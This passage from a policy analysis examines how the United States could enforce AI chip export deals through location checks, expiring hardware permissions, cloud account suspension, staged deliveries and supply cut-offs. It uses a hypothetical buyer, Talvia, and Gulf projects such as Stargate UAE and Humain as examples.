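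These racks are still much easier to maintain than a lithography machine. Technicians can slide out one tray at a time, and several companies in Asia, Europe and the United States make pumps and cooling units. A buyer of GB300 racks probably depends on its suppliers more than a buyer of H100 servers does, but far less than a chip factory depends on ASML. Data centres have used such racks widely only since about 2025, so operators have little experience yet with pumps, seals and hoses wearing out.

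## Could the chips be switched off from a distance?

A buyer can keep its chips running for years without the supplier's help, and a recall requires people inside the data centre. A remote off switch would solve both problems for the supplier, but as of December 2026 there is no public evidence that any AI chip on sale has one. The United States can stop a foreign customer's work remotely only if an American company runs the data centre or provides the AI model.

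| Method | Does it exist today? | How quickly could use stop? | What could the host government do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check on the chip's location | Yes, for some chips | The check does not stop the chip | Forbid operators to take part |
| A permission the chip needs to keep running | No, only designs | When the permission runs out, perhaps within weeks | Little, unless its engineers can defeat the mechanism |
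| An American operator closes accounts | Yes | Within minutes | Seize the site and restart the machines |
| An American developer withdraws a hosted model | Yes | Within minutes | Switch to another model |

### Checking where a chip is

Location verification relies on the time signals take to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature proves which chip replied, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. Checks from several servers narrow down the area.

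*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that several dozen trusted servers would be enough for this method and would cost less than $1 million over several years. It rates the software version as needing engineering work but no new research. A version with strong protection against tampering is further off.

Nvidia already offers a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which covers more than 100,000 GPUs and lets customers prove which chips they have and where they are. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use the tool, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

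*NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) notes that the announcement gave no start date and no penalty for refusing. It also cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that signal timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That could show that a chip had left Talvia, but not that it had moved to a neighbouring data centre. Fleet Intelligence relies on signed reports, which reportedly work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so Talvia's older H100s could not produce them.

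Even a perfect location check would have missed Talvia's breach, because the chips never moved. The embargoed company rented them over the internet. To catch it, the United States would have needed to know who the operator's customers were. Nvidia now asks cloud companies for customer lists before it allocates chips to them, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). But an operator can take on a new customer after delivery, or leave one off the list.

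### Permissions that expire

A buyer could disconnect the data centre from the internet to block a remote "off" command, so designers have proposed chips that stop unless they keep receiving permission to run. The manufacturer builds a public key into each chip, and the licensing authority holds the matching private key. To renew its permission, the chip produces a random number. The authority signs a message containing that number and an allowance, such as 30 days of use. The chip uses the public key to check the signature, then adds the allowance, which runs down as the chip works. The buyer cannot reuse an old message, because the chip produces a new number each time. An operator could carry the message into the building on a memory stick, so the chips would not need an internet connection.

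*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design in which a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its permission expires. In another design, thousands of small security blocks each control a piece of essential circuitry, so a tamperer would have to defeat many of them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Intel has already sold server processors with locked features that customers pay to unlock.

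These designs still need research and development. By one estimate, leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another four years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, the first chips might appear between mid-2028 and early 2031. They could then spread quickly, because chips less than two years old would make up about 84% of world computing power if it keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. But chips already installed would not gain the switch, and other countries' manufacturers might not adopt it.

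A state with good laboratories and thousands of chips to experiment on might eventually defeat the mechanism. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends aiming for hardware that shows when someone has interfered with it, rather than hardware that nobody can break into. Nuclear inspectors use seals in a similar way. For chips, this approach works only if inspectors can examine them or the chips can report interference themselves.

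Nuclear suppliers had no such switch, so they had to wait for the buyer's loaded and stored fuel to run out. An expiring permission would resemble a monthly fuel reload that the buyer cannot stockpile. If Talvia's chips had 30-day permissions and the United States refused to renew them, the chips would stop after 15 days on average. Talvia would lose about $5.6 million a day in rent, using the earlier figures for 100,000 chips. The supplier could restart the chips within a day by issuing new permissions.

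### Data centres run by American companies

A cloud company can stop a customer's work without any special feature in the chip. Its engineers, often working from another country, control the software that checks passwords and assigns machines to customers. Cloud companies routinely suspend accounts.

If an American company had run Talvia's data centres, it could have closed the embargoed tenant's account within minutes of an order from Washington. The tenant would have lost access to the 25,000 chips it was using, while Talvia's hospitals and ministries kept using the other 75,000. A recall or a cut-off of future supply could not target the tenant as precisely.

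In July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by the Russian company Rosneft, and Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. The dispute concerned email and office software, but a host country could put the same legal pressure on an American data-centre operator.

Talvia's government could also send police to seize the site and cut its outside connections, so that the company could no longer send commands to the machines. The government would probably lose access to much of the data, because the company would hold the encryption keys. But today's chips will work for any operator. Technicians could erase the servers, reinstall the software and start again without official support for the chips, perhaps within a few weeks if they had run such a cluster before.

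Russia made a seizure of this kind in July 2023, when it put the local businesses of Danone and Carlsberg under state management. But a government that did this to a data centre would turn a dispute about one tenant into an open break with the supplier, and would risk losing the chips it had not yet received. An American operator therefore lets the United States impose a quick, targeted penalty, but the penalty lasts only as long as the host government prefers negotiating to seizing the site.

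### Withdrawing a hosted model

Many organisations use AI without having their own chips. They send requests over the internet to a model on servers that the developer owns or rents. Customers never receive a copy of the model, so they cannot keep using it if the developer cuts off their access.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, an American AI developer, to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Access returned on 1 July. The article describes the episode as part of an informal licensing system for AI models, not as a punishment for a foreign buyer. But a similar order could punish such a buyer, because developers can block customers by country.

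A withdrawal hurts a customer less if it has alternatives. When OpenAI began blocking access from China in July 2024, Chinese developers offered its customers discounts to switch. A Talvian ministry could move to another company's model, or download an open-weight model (one whose file the developer has published) and run it on Talvia's own chips. The developer cannot take back downloaded copies.

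The withdrawal also hurts the supplier's side, because the developer loses sales every day it lasts. But a country that relies wholly on hosted American models could lose them overnight, while a country with its own chips and downloaded models could carry on. This may be one reason governments want to own chips.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Congress is close to requiring checks on exported AI chips. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 its lead House sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Secretary one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips that are exported or transferred abroad. The term covers location checks by signal timing, but also regular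 on-site audits and confirmations from a reliable American company, so an exporter might comply without changing the chips.

The amendment states that it does not direct the Secretary to require anything that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing stops a device from working outside a permitted area. The amendment also does not order physical changes to hardware for location checks.

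But this wording does not forbid a kill switch. The amendment leaves the government's other export-control powers intact, and BIS can attach conditions to licences. The amendment also requires the Secretary to review stronger mechanisms within two years, including ways to prevent unauthorised use, and lets the Secretary mandate some of them later. Talvia could reasonably conclude that the act would not require a switch in its next chips, but would have no guarantee about chips it buys in 2030.

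House and Senate leaders have agreed to put the act in the defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December 2026. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act will probably become law, but as of 4 December neither chamber had voted on the final package.

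In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) notes that Foster has nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's decision to require foreign cloud companies to use its own location tool suggests that tracking is feasible, as Foster says, but it doesn't show that the checks are accurate enough to stop a careful smuggler.

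Supporters answer that smuggling is already a serious problem. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Location checks could help detect smuggling, even if they could not stop smuggled chips from running.

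Nvidia has a separate objection to kill switches. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips did not have them and should not, because any built-in way of disabling a chip would be a weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. The concern is reasonable, because the same model of chip may run hospitals, banks and military systems in many countries. If chips relied on expiring permissions instead, an attacker could not stop them just by sending a command. But a long outage at the authority that issued the permissions would also stop honest customers' chips.

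### China's questions about the H20

A seller can lose business over a suspected off switch even if the switch does not exist. The H20 is a slower AI chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules. In July 2025, soon after the United States agreed to let sales resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking, and claims by American experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

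Nvidia replied that its chips had no "backdoors" that would let anyone control them remotely, and nobody has published evidence of one in the H20. In the following weeks, Chinese authorities nevertheless discouraged companies from buying the chip. In July 2026, Beijing denounced the Chip Security Act and two related bills as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

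China is a poor guide to how other buyers would react. Its government already wanted companies to use Chinese chips, and the security concern gave it another reason to press them. A US ally might find American control less alarming. Still, Nvidia had to deny that its chips had a kill switch and defend itself over a bill that Congress had not passed, which helps to explain why it opposes kill switches so firmly.

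### Would buyers accept a switch?

A remote off switch would make the supplier's threat credible and quick to carry out, but it would also give buyers a reason to choose another supplier. That reason would be stronger if the alternative were cheaper or the buyer thought a shutdown more likely.

Suppose Talvia can buy its next 60,000 chips, fitted with a remote off switch, from an American company for $2.4 billion. A rival offers the same computing power without a switch for 30% more, so avoiding the switch costs Talvia $720 million. On the earlier estimates of rental income, the chips would earn about $4.9 billion over five years if they aged slowly and $2.2 billion if they aged fast.

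If Talvia cares only about this income, it should pay the extra $720 million only if it puts the risk of a permanent shutdown soon after delivery above about 15% (if the chips age slowly) or 32% (if they age fast). If the rival charges only 5% more, these thresholds fall to about 2% and 5%. A short shutdown would matter much less. One lasting 19 days, the length of time Anthropic's models were withdrawn, would cost Talvia about $64 million in rent.

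A government that plans to keep its promises might put the risk of a permanent shutdown well below 15%. But it also has to consider whether a future US president might use the switch in an unrelated dispute, such as one over trade. If the chips run Talvia's hospitals or air defences, lost rent understates the harm, and Talvia might pay far more than 30% extra to avoid the switch.

Buyers already worry that American cloud companies could cut them off. In April 2025 Microsoft promised European customers that it would go to court to fight any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and that it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland. Promises like these help Microsoft sell its services, but they make a remote shutdown slower and less certain.

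The Chip Security Act includes a waiver in case its checks drive buyers away. Under Huizenga's amendment, the Commerce Secretary would assess foreign competitors' chips every year. The Secretary could waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they placed an undue burden on American companies and enough foreign chips without such checks were available.

A switch could also increase sales. The United States may refuse to sell chips to a country it does not fully trust, but agree if it can turn them off later. The amendment goes partway by inviting the Secretary to recommend looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms. A buyer may well prefer American chips with a switch to no American chips at all.

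Another way to reassure buyers is to share control. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the main objection to remote disablement is political, because many states would not accept one government having that much power over their computers. Some researchers have proposed requiring several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip, though nobody has worked out the details. If Talvia's allies were among those governments, Talvia would have less to fear from a sudden change of policy in Washington. But those allies could also block a shutdown after a real breach, so the threat of one would deter Talvia less.

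## How badly would losing future shipments hurt a buyer?

A cut-off hurts most when a buyer has received only a small part of what it plans to own. The big Gulf buyers are in that position, and a cut-off at the end of 2026 would deny them at least four-fifths of the computing power they plan to install. A buyer satisfied with the chips it has would lose much less because a data centre, unlike a reactor that runs out of fuel, keeps running without new shipments.

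### Planned purchases against installed stock

A simple measure of a buyer's dependence on future shipments is the number of chips it still expects divided by the number it already has. Talvia has 100,000 chips and expects 60,000 more, so its ratio is 0.6. A cut-off would leave it with 100,000 chips instead of 160,000, or 38% fewer than it planned. If it had expected 400,000 more, a ratio of 4, a cut-off would leave it with 80% fewer than it planned.

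How many chips a buyer needs depends on what it wants to do with them. Talvia can keep today's services running by replacing only the chips that fail for good, which is 1% to 9% of its stock a year on the earlier estimates. To keep its share of the world's computing power while the total grows 2.5-fold a year, it has to buy 1.5 times its existing stock every year, or 150,000 H100-equivalents in the first year and 375,000 in the second. If world growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, Talvia would need to buy only the equivalent of half its stock each year.

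A reactor operator's needs are much steadier. It replaces about a third of the core at each refuelling, however many reactors other countries build.

### What the Gulf buyers have and what they plan

In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United States launched a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes as the largest outside the United States. Its first part is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building in five phases. G42's data-centre company has finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and is now testing them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The research firm TrendForce estimates that 200 megawatts can power about 100,000 GB300 chips, as reported in The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI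 datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. At that rate, the whole cluster would hold about 500,000.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects that the cluster will reach full size in early 2028, at a cost of $37.9 billion and with the computing power of about two million H100s. That is a tenth of the world's AI computing power in March 2026. If the world total keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the cluster will account for only about 1.6% of it by March 2028.

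The 35,000 GB300s that the United States approved for G42 in November 2025 would need about 66 megawatts, or 7% of the cluster's power (13% if the approval counts boards with two GPUs each). According to Malay Mail (2025), a draft of the wider deal would have let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year until at least 2027, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies.

Humain, in Saudi Arabia, has a similar gap between its approvals and its plans. It also has approval for 35,000 GB300s, but plans to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia products over three years, some of them in the United States (HUMAIN, 2025). Hancock reports that in October 2026 Humain announced a smaller step with Nvidia, of around 27,000 GPUs, with large deployments from mid-2027.

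The table shows how much of each plan would be missing after a cut-off. It assumes that the Abu Dhabi cluster has chips for 200 megawatts at the end of 2026 and grows at a steady rate to 1 gigawatt by the end of March 2028. It also assumes that Humain has its 35,000 chips at the end of 2026 and receives the rest at a steady rate until November 2028.

| Date of the cut-off | Missing from the 1-gigawatt cluster | Missing from the 5-gigawatt campus | Missing from Humain's 600,000 |
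|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 80% | 96% | 94% |
| Mid-2027 | 48% | 90% | 70% |
| End of 2027 | 16% | 83% | 45% |
| End of March 2028 | None | 80% | 33% |

On this schedule, the United States would lose most of its leverage over the first cluster within about a year but keep its leverage over the campus for much longer. The Abu Dhabi figures probably understate what the buyer would lose, because they are in megawatts and later chips will do more computing per megawatt than earlier ones.

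Both plans could be delayed or scaled back, and a buyer loses nothing if a supplier withholds chips the buyer would never have bought. In March 2026 Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, relays a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that the UAE has since been redesigning the campus as a network of smaller sites, some possibly underground. Reuters could not establish how the change would affect the schedule.

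Much of the missing computing power would also have served American customers. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the user of the Abu Dhabi cluster. Amazon plans to deploy and manage up to 150,000 AI chips at a site in Riyadh, according to its *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025). Fifty of the 84 megawatts in Humain's October plan are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If these projects stopped, the American companies would lose the computing power, while the Gulf states would lose rent, jobs and some prestige.

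The host's own losses would include whatever it had already built for the missing chips. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), a Saudi state fund agreed in November 2026 to lend Humain up to $293 million for GPUs that would use about 25 megawatts. It also agreed to lend up to $373 million for substations and power lines that could serve up to 1 gigawatt. If chip deliveries stopped, most of that grid capacity would go unused until Humain found other chips or customers for the electricity.

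### Other American chips

A buyer in a commercial dispute with Nvidia can turn to AMD. According to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026), AMD chips are already serving customers in Saudi Arabia, and AMD, Cisco and Humain plan to add as much as 250 megawatts of capacity from 2027 and reach up to 1 gigawatt by 2030. Google also designs powerful AI chips.

A second American supplier gets Talvia a better price but doesn't protect it from a cut-off by the US government, because export controls depend on a chip's performance, not on which company designed it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the rules on some sales to China. It applies the same limits on processing power and memory speed to Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to a summary by PolicyRisk.

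### How US rules reach foreign chips

A buyer might look for a chip designed in Europe, South Korea or Japan instead. The United States can often block these too, under the foreign direct product rule. The rule covers a foreign-made chip if it was made with certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment was. The chip must also either exceed set performance limits or involve a company on a US blacklist.

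Most advanced chips meet the condition on technology. Chip designers rely heavily on software from the American companies Cadence and Synopsys, and nearly every advanced factory uses machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA. So a European company that designed an AI chip and had it made in Taiwan would probably need a US licence to sell it to a country under a cut-off. The Taiwanese factory has a strong reason to obey US rules, because it needs American machines, spare parts and customers.

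BIS has had a worldwide licence requirement for the most advanced chips since 2025, but in July 2026 it was enforcing the requirement only for certain countries and for companies from arms-embargoed countries, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). To cut off another country, BIS might only have to start enforcing the existing requirement for that country.

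### Huawei and other Chinese chips

Huawei is the most obvious supplier outside American control. Its Ascend 910C chip does about 80% as many operations a second as an H100 and about a third as many as a GB300, according to published specifications. Huawei makes up for this by connecting more chips. SemiAnalysis calculated in 2025 that a system of 384 Ascend chips had about 1.7 times the computing power of a previous-generation Nvidia rack of 72 chips, but used nearly four times as much electricity. The extra electricity would matter less in the Gulf than in most places because energy is cheap there.

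Supply is a bigger problem. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If all of them were 910Cs, they would have equalled about 160,000 H100s, or 8% of the planned Abu Dhabi cluster. Huawei reportedly aimed to make 600,000 of these chips in 2026, equal to about 24% of the cluster.

Most of this output stays in China, which is itself short of chips, as the black-market prices for H100s show. In mid-2025 Huawei was reportedly offering only a few thousand older chips to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, and had not yet closed a deal. Its output has probably grown since, and other Chinese companies such as Cambricon also make AI chips. But a Gulf buyer that lost hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips could hardly replace them from China within a year or two, unless Beijing put it ahead of Chinese companies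 for political reasons.

American law adds another obstacle. Fortune (2025) reports that the Commerce Department moved against Chinese-made chips in May 2025, while the Trump administration was opening sales to the Gulf. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world risked breaking US export rules, because Huawei had probably needed American technology to make them.

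This warning matters most to buyers who still hope to get American chips. If the United States had already stopped all deliveries to Talvia, Talvia would have much less to lose by buying from Huawei. A partial cut-off may therefore keep Talvia away from Huawei for longer than a total one, because Talvia would still have American deliveries to lose.

Talvia could also try Chinese chips much more easily than a reactor operator can try a new fuel. Ukraine took well over a decade to replace its Russian fuel. Talvia could run Huawei chips in one hall of a data centre and Nvidia chips in the next, without needing approval from a safety regulator. Its programmers would have to adapt software written for Nvidia's tools, which might take months for common AI models and longer for unusual ones.

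### Renting and stockpiling

Talvia could rent chips in another country. At $2.74 an hour and 85% use, renting 60,000 H100s costs about $1.2 billion a year, so in two years Talvia would spend as much as it would have paid to buy them. Chips to rent were also hard to find during the 2026 shortage. Washington could probably block these rentals too, since it already restricts large-scale rentals by companies from arms-embargoed countries and could add Talvia to the list.

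Some Gulf companies are putting chips in the United States. Humain plans to, and the Abu Dhabi company Aleria is adding an American data centre, according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026). These chips need no export licence, but they don't protect the buyer in a dispute, because a US court or agency can reach the chips directly.

Stockpiling works badly for chips. A spare reload of reactor fuel is as useful after two years in storage as on the day it arrived. An AI chip stored for two years will still work, but if performance per chip keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, a new chip will do about 2.6 times as much work. The owner will also have missed two years of rental income, about $41,000 per H100 at the price above.

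A buyer who fears a cut-off would do better to buy early and install the chips at once than to store them. But it would then need buildings, power and customers for more chips than it had planned to run, and these take longer to arrange than storage space. Some governments may still try to stockpile. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that states which expect a global ban on advanced AI development might stockpile chips before it takes effect. A state that expected a cut-off would have the same incentive.

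### Chips and reactor fuel compared

The table compares a one-gigawatt reactor that loses its fuel supply with a data centre that loses its supply of new chips.

| | Reactor without new fuel | Data centre without new chips |
|---|---|---|
| Time until output falls | Up to about a year, plus a year for each spare reload | Slow decline over many years, if the owner can repair the chips |
| Depth of the fall | To zero | 1% to 9% of chips a year, but more than half its share of world computing power each year at current growth |
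| Substitutes | Several enrichment companies, but a new maker of fuel assemblies can take years | Chinese chips in limited numbers, or rented computing power if Washington allows it |
| Stockpiling | Cheap, and fuel keeps well | Expensive, because stored chips fall behind new ones |
| Harm to the public | Dearer electricity and perhaps blackouts | Today's services continue, but new ones arrive late or cost more |

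The UAE could in principle lose supplies of both reactor fuel and AI chips. Four South Korean-built reactors generate about a quarter of its electricity, and its planned AI campus could use as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). If the reactors ran out of fuel and shut down, households would notice within hours, whereas a halt in new chip shipments would only leave the country with more spare electricity than it had planned.

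The financial loss is also less certain for chips than for nuclear fuel. An idle reactor costs Talvia $450 million to $500 million a year. In the slow-ageing case, the 60,000 undelivered chips would have earned about $4.9 billion over five years and cost $2.4 billion to buy, so a cut-off costs Talvia about $2.5 billion. In the fast-ageing case, they would have earned only $2.2 billion, so a cut-off saves Talvia $200 million. These figures exclude running costs, which would make owning the chips less profitable in both cases.

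A government with larger ambitions will care more about how its computing power compares with others' than about rent. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continues, a site that matched the largest on the day of a cut-off would have half the computing power of the largest after seven months and about a thirty-fifth after three years.

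### Does selling chips create dependence or give it away?

Supporters of chip exports argue that every sale makes the buyer more dependent on American technology. In *Global Compute and National Security*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research centre, Egan (2025) argues that the country that leads in supplying computing power worldwide will have "critical leverage over the rules and norms governing its use". Egan also warns that if the United States restricts sales too heavily, partners may lose trust in American suppliers and help create a market for others. China's investments could eventually produce a supply chain that the United States does not control.

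The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) likewise favours deeper partnerships with the Gulf, mainly so that the United States and its partners have more computing power than China. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, encourages this view. "We are not hedging. We are not diversifying away," he says in the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. He has an incentive to say this because he wants more chips, but the Gulf's orders are overwhelmingly for American chips, which supports his claim.

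Critics think the supplier's power shrinks with each delivery. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) argues that Gulf states, which long funded American AI companies, have now begun "to appropriate critical elements of American tech's infrastructure" by bringing them inside their own borders. Barnett writes about whether governments could restrain dangerous AI development, not about trade disputes, but his reasoning applies here too. He thinks it is much easier to track chips as they leave a few factories than to find them after they have been sold and distributed, and that the spread of AI hardware, once wide, might be practically irreversible.

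The two sides disagree partly because supporters are thinking of the chips a buyer will want next year, while critics are thinking of the chips it already has. Egan partly addresses the critics' concern by recommending that the United States keep the most advanced AI training at home and with its closest allies, and provide partners with less than the most powerful computing capacity. Egan also wants safeguards to stop the Gulf states from overtaking the United States in computing power.

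Which side is right depends on how fast the buyer's needs grow. If Talvia wants to hold its share of a total that grows 2.5-fold a year, next year's purchases will always matter more to it than all the chips it already has, so sales create dependence. If growth slows, or Talvia has enough chips for the services it cares about, each delivery makes it less dependent. In either case, Talvia's engineers will know Nvidia's tools best, which adds some dependence, but they could keep using those tools on the installed chips.

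### Three limits of a supply threat

#### The harm comes slowly

A cut-off does no harm until the buyer misses a delivery, and the harm is then limited to what that delivery was worth. It does not take away computing power the embargoed tenant is already using.

The delay gives Talvia time to look for other suppliers, lobby in Washington and wait for a change of government. But in the nuclear cases, a distant threat could still work. South Korea and Taiwan gave in to threats over reactors that were not yet running, because their governments were planning years ahead. A Gulf state that is already paying for gigawatts of grid connections is also planning years ahead.

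#### The threat fades as the order fills up

Suppose the embargoed tenant pays $1 an hour more than the market price for each of Talvia's 25,000 chips. At 85% use, this earns Talvia an extra $186 million a year. On the slow-ageing estimates, each chip still to come is worth about $42,000 to Talvia (five years' rent minus the purchase price). If Talvia is certain that the United States will detect the breach and end supply, the loss it expects is greater than a year of extra rent as long as at least 4,500 chips are still to come.

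If Talvia thinks it has only a one-in-ten chance of being caught and punished, 45,000 chips must still be undelivered to deter it. If chips age fast, they earn less than they cost, so no number of undelivered chips would deter a buyer interested only in rent.

Once the last chip has arrived, threatening to cut off supply can work only if Talvia wants another order. This is less of a problem for a fuel supplier, because a reactor may need new fuel for 60 years.

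#### A single grave breach may be irreversible

Suppose people working for Talvia steal an American AI developer's newest model. Training such a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but running it takes a cluster of only a few, as Barnett points out. Talvia already has far more GPUs than it would need to run the model. The largest models that anyone can download take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett adds that a state that deleted every copy of a model might be unable to prove it to other states.

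Ending chip supply would not recover the model or stop Talvia from using it. Recalling all 100,000 chips would also fail if Talvia kept a few servers or gave a copy of the model to someone else. Nuclear suppliers have a similar problem, since a fuel cut-off cannot take away the knowledge a country gains from testing a bomb. But inspectors can weigh and remove plutonium, as the United States demanded in Taiwan, and nobody can do that with a model file.

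A threat to cut off supply can prevent theft only by convincing Talvia's government beforehand that the model is worth less than the future chips it would lose. That may well be false for a model with serious military uses. In that case, the developer's own security matters much more than any penalty in the chip deal.

### How delivery in stages preserves the threat

If the United States shipped all of Talvia's 60,000 chips at once, it would have none left to withhold. If it instead shipped 7,500 every three months for two years, it could still withhold 45,000 after the second delivery and 30,000 after the fourth.

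Inspections between deliveries also strengthen the threat. In the example above, Talvia expects a one-in-ten chance of punishment, so the threat stops outweighing the tenant's money soon after the second delivery. If better inspections raise that chance to one in two, about 9,000 undelivered chips are enough to outweigh the money, and the threat lasts until the seventh of the eight deliveries. The United States can extend the threat further by agreeing on the next order before the current one is complete.

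The UAE has received its chips in stages, though not always in a way that would preserve leverage. *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the first export licences after the May 2025 deal covered data centres run by American companies but not G42. G42's approval followed in November 2025. The first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had reached the UAE by May 2026, according to the country's embassy.

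In July 2026 BIS went much further and let UAE government agencies, eight American technology companies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42 receive advanced chips without individual licences. Other companies in the UAE still need a licence or BIS approval. For G42 and Core42, the permission expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep it. Under the Federal Register notice, the permission does not override rules on end uses and end users.

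The expiry date gives G42 a reason to behave well until April. But the rule doesn't limit how many chips G42 can receive before then, so G42 also has a reason to take as many as Nvidia can supply and its buildings can hold. A limit on deliveries in each period would keep more of the order undelivered. If G42 becomes an American company, the United States will gain more direct legal power over it, though the chips will still be in Abu Dhabi.

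G42 is also testing a system that would show American officials who is using its chips. The embassy says the system tracks every workload on the cluster, and Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, has called it a voluntary framework. If it works as described, it could provide the checks that should come between deliveries. It would have revealed Talvia's embargoed tenant if the operator had reported its customers honestly.

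Under staged delivery, G42 and its partners have to commit billions of dollars to buildings and power before they know whether the later chips will come, and lenders are likely to charge for that risk. A buyer in this position may also take more interest in Huawei.

The supplier may also be tempted to use each stage to ask for something else. The first UAE licences came after the country had made concrete plans to invest a matching amount in the United States, according to The New Arab's *US approves Nvidia AI chip exports to UAE*. When the Bureau of Industry and Security loosened the rules in July 2026, it noted that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investment in American AI infrastructure. If the next delivery depends on investment as well as security, the UAE cannot be sure of getting its chips just by keeping embargoed companies out of its data centres, so the threat of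 losing shipments gives it less reason to keep them out.

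## Would the United States carry out a cut-off, and what happened when it did?

Since 2022 the United States has stopped selling its best AI chips to China, banned and then re-allowed a weaker chip, and required licenses for chip exports to five friendlier countries. A buyer therefore has good reason to believe that Washington is willing to end deliveries, but less reason to believe that a cut-off would last or that keeping its own promises would protect it from one. The United States did not recover installed chips in any of these cases.

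### China after October 2022

In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and it normally refused them. The aim was to slow China's military use of AI rather than to punish a broken deal, so Chinese companies could do nothing to get their supply back.

The limits covered both how fast a chip processes data and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia reduced only the exchange speed and sold China the A800 and H800 instead. The H800 did as many operations a second as an H100 but exchanged data less than half as fast. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by amending the 2022 rule.

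Chinese companies used that year to stock up. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, most of them for delivery in 2024. The amended rule took effect before those deliveries were due.

The chips already in China kept running, and local workshops repaired them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and released it in December 2024, more than a year after the United States banned further sales of that chip.

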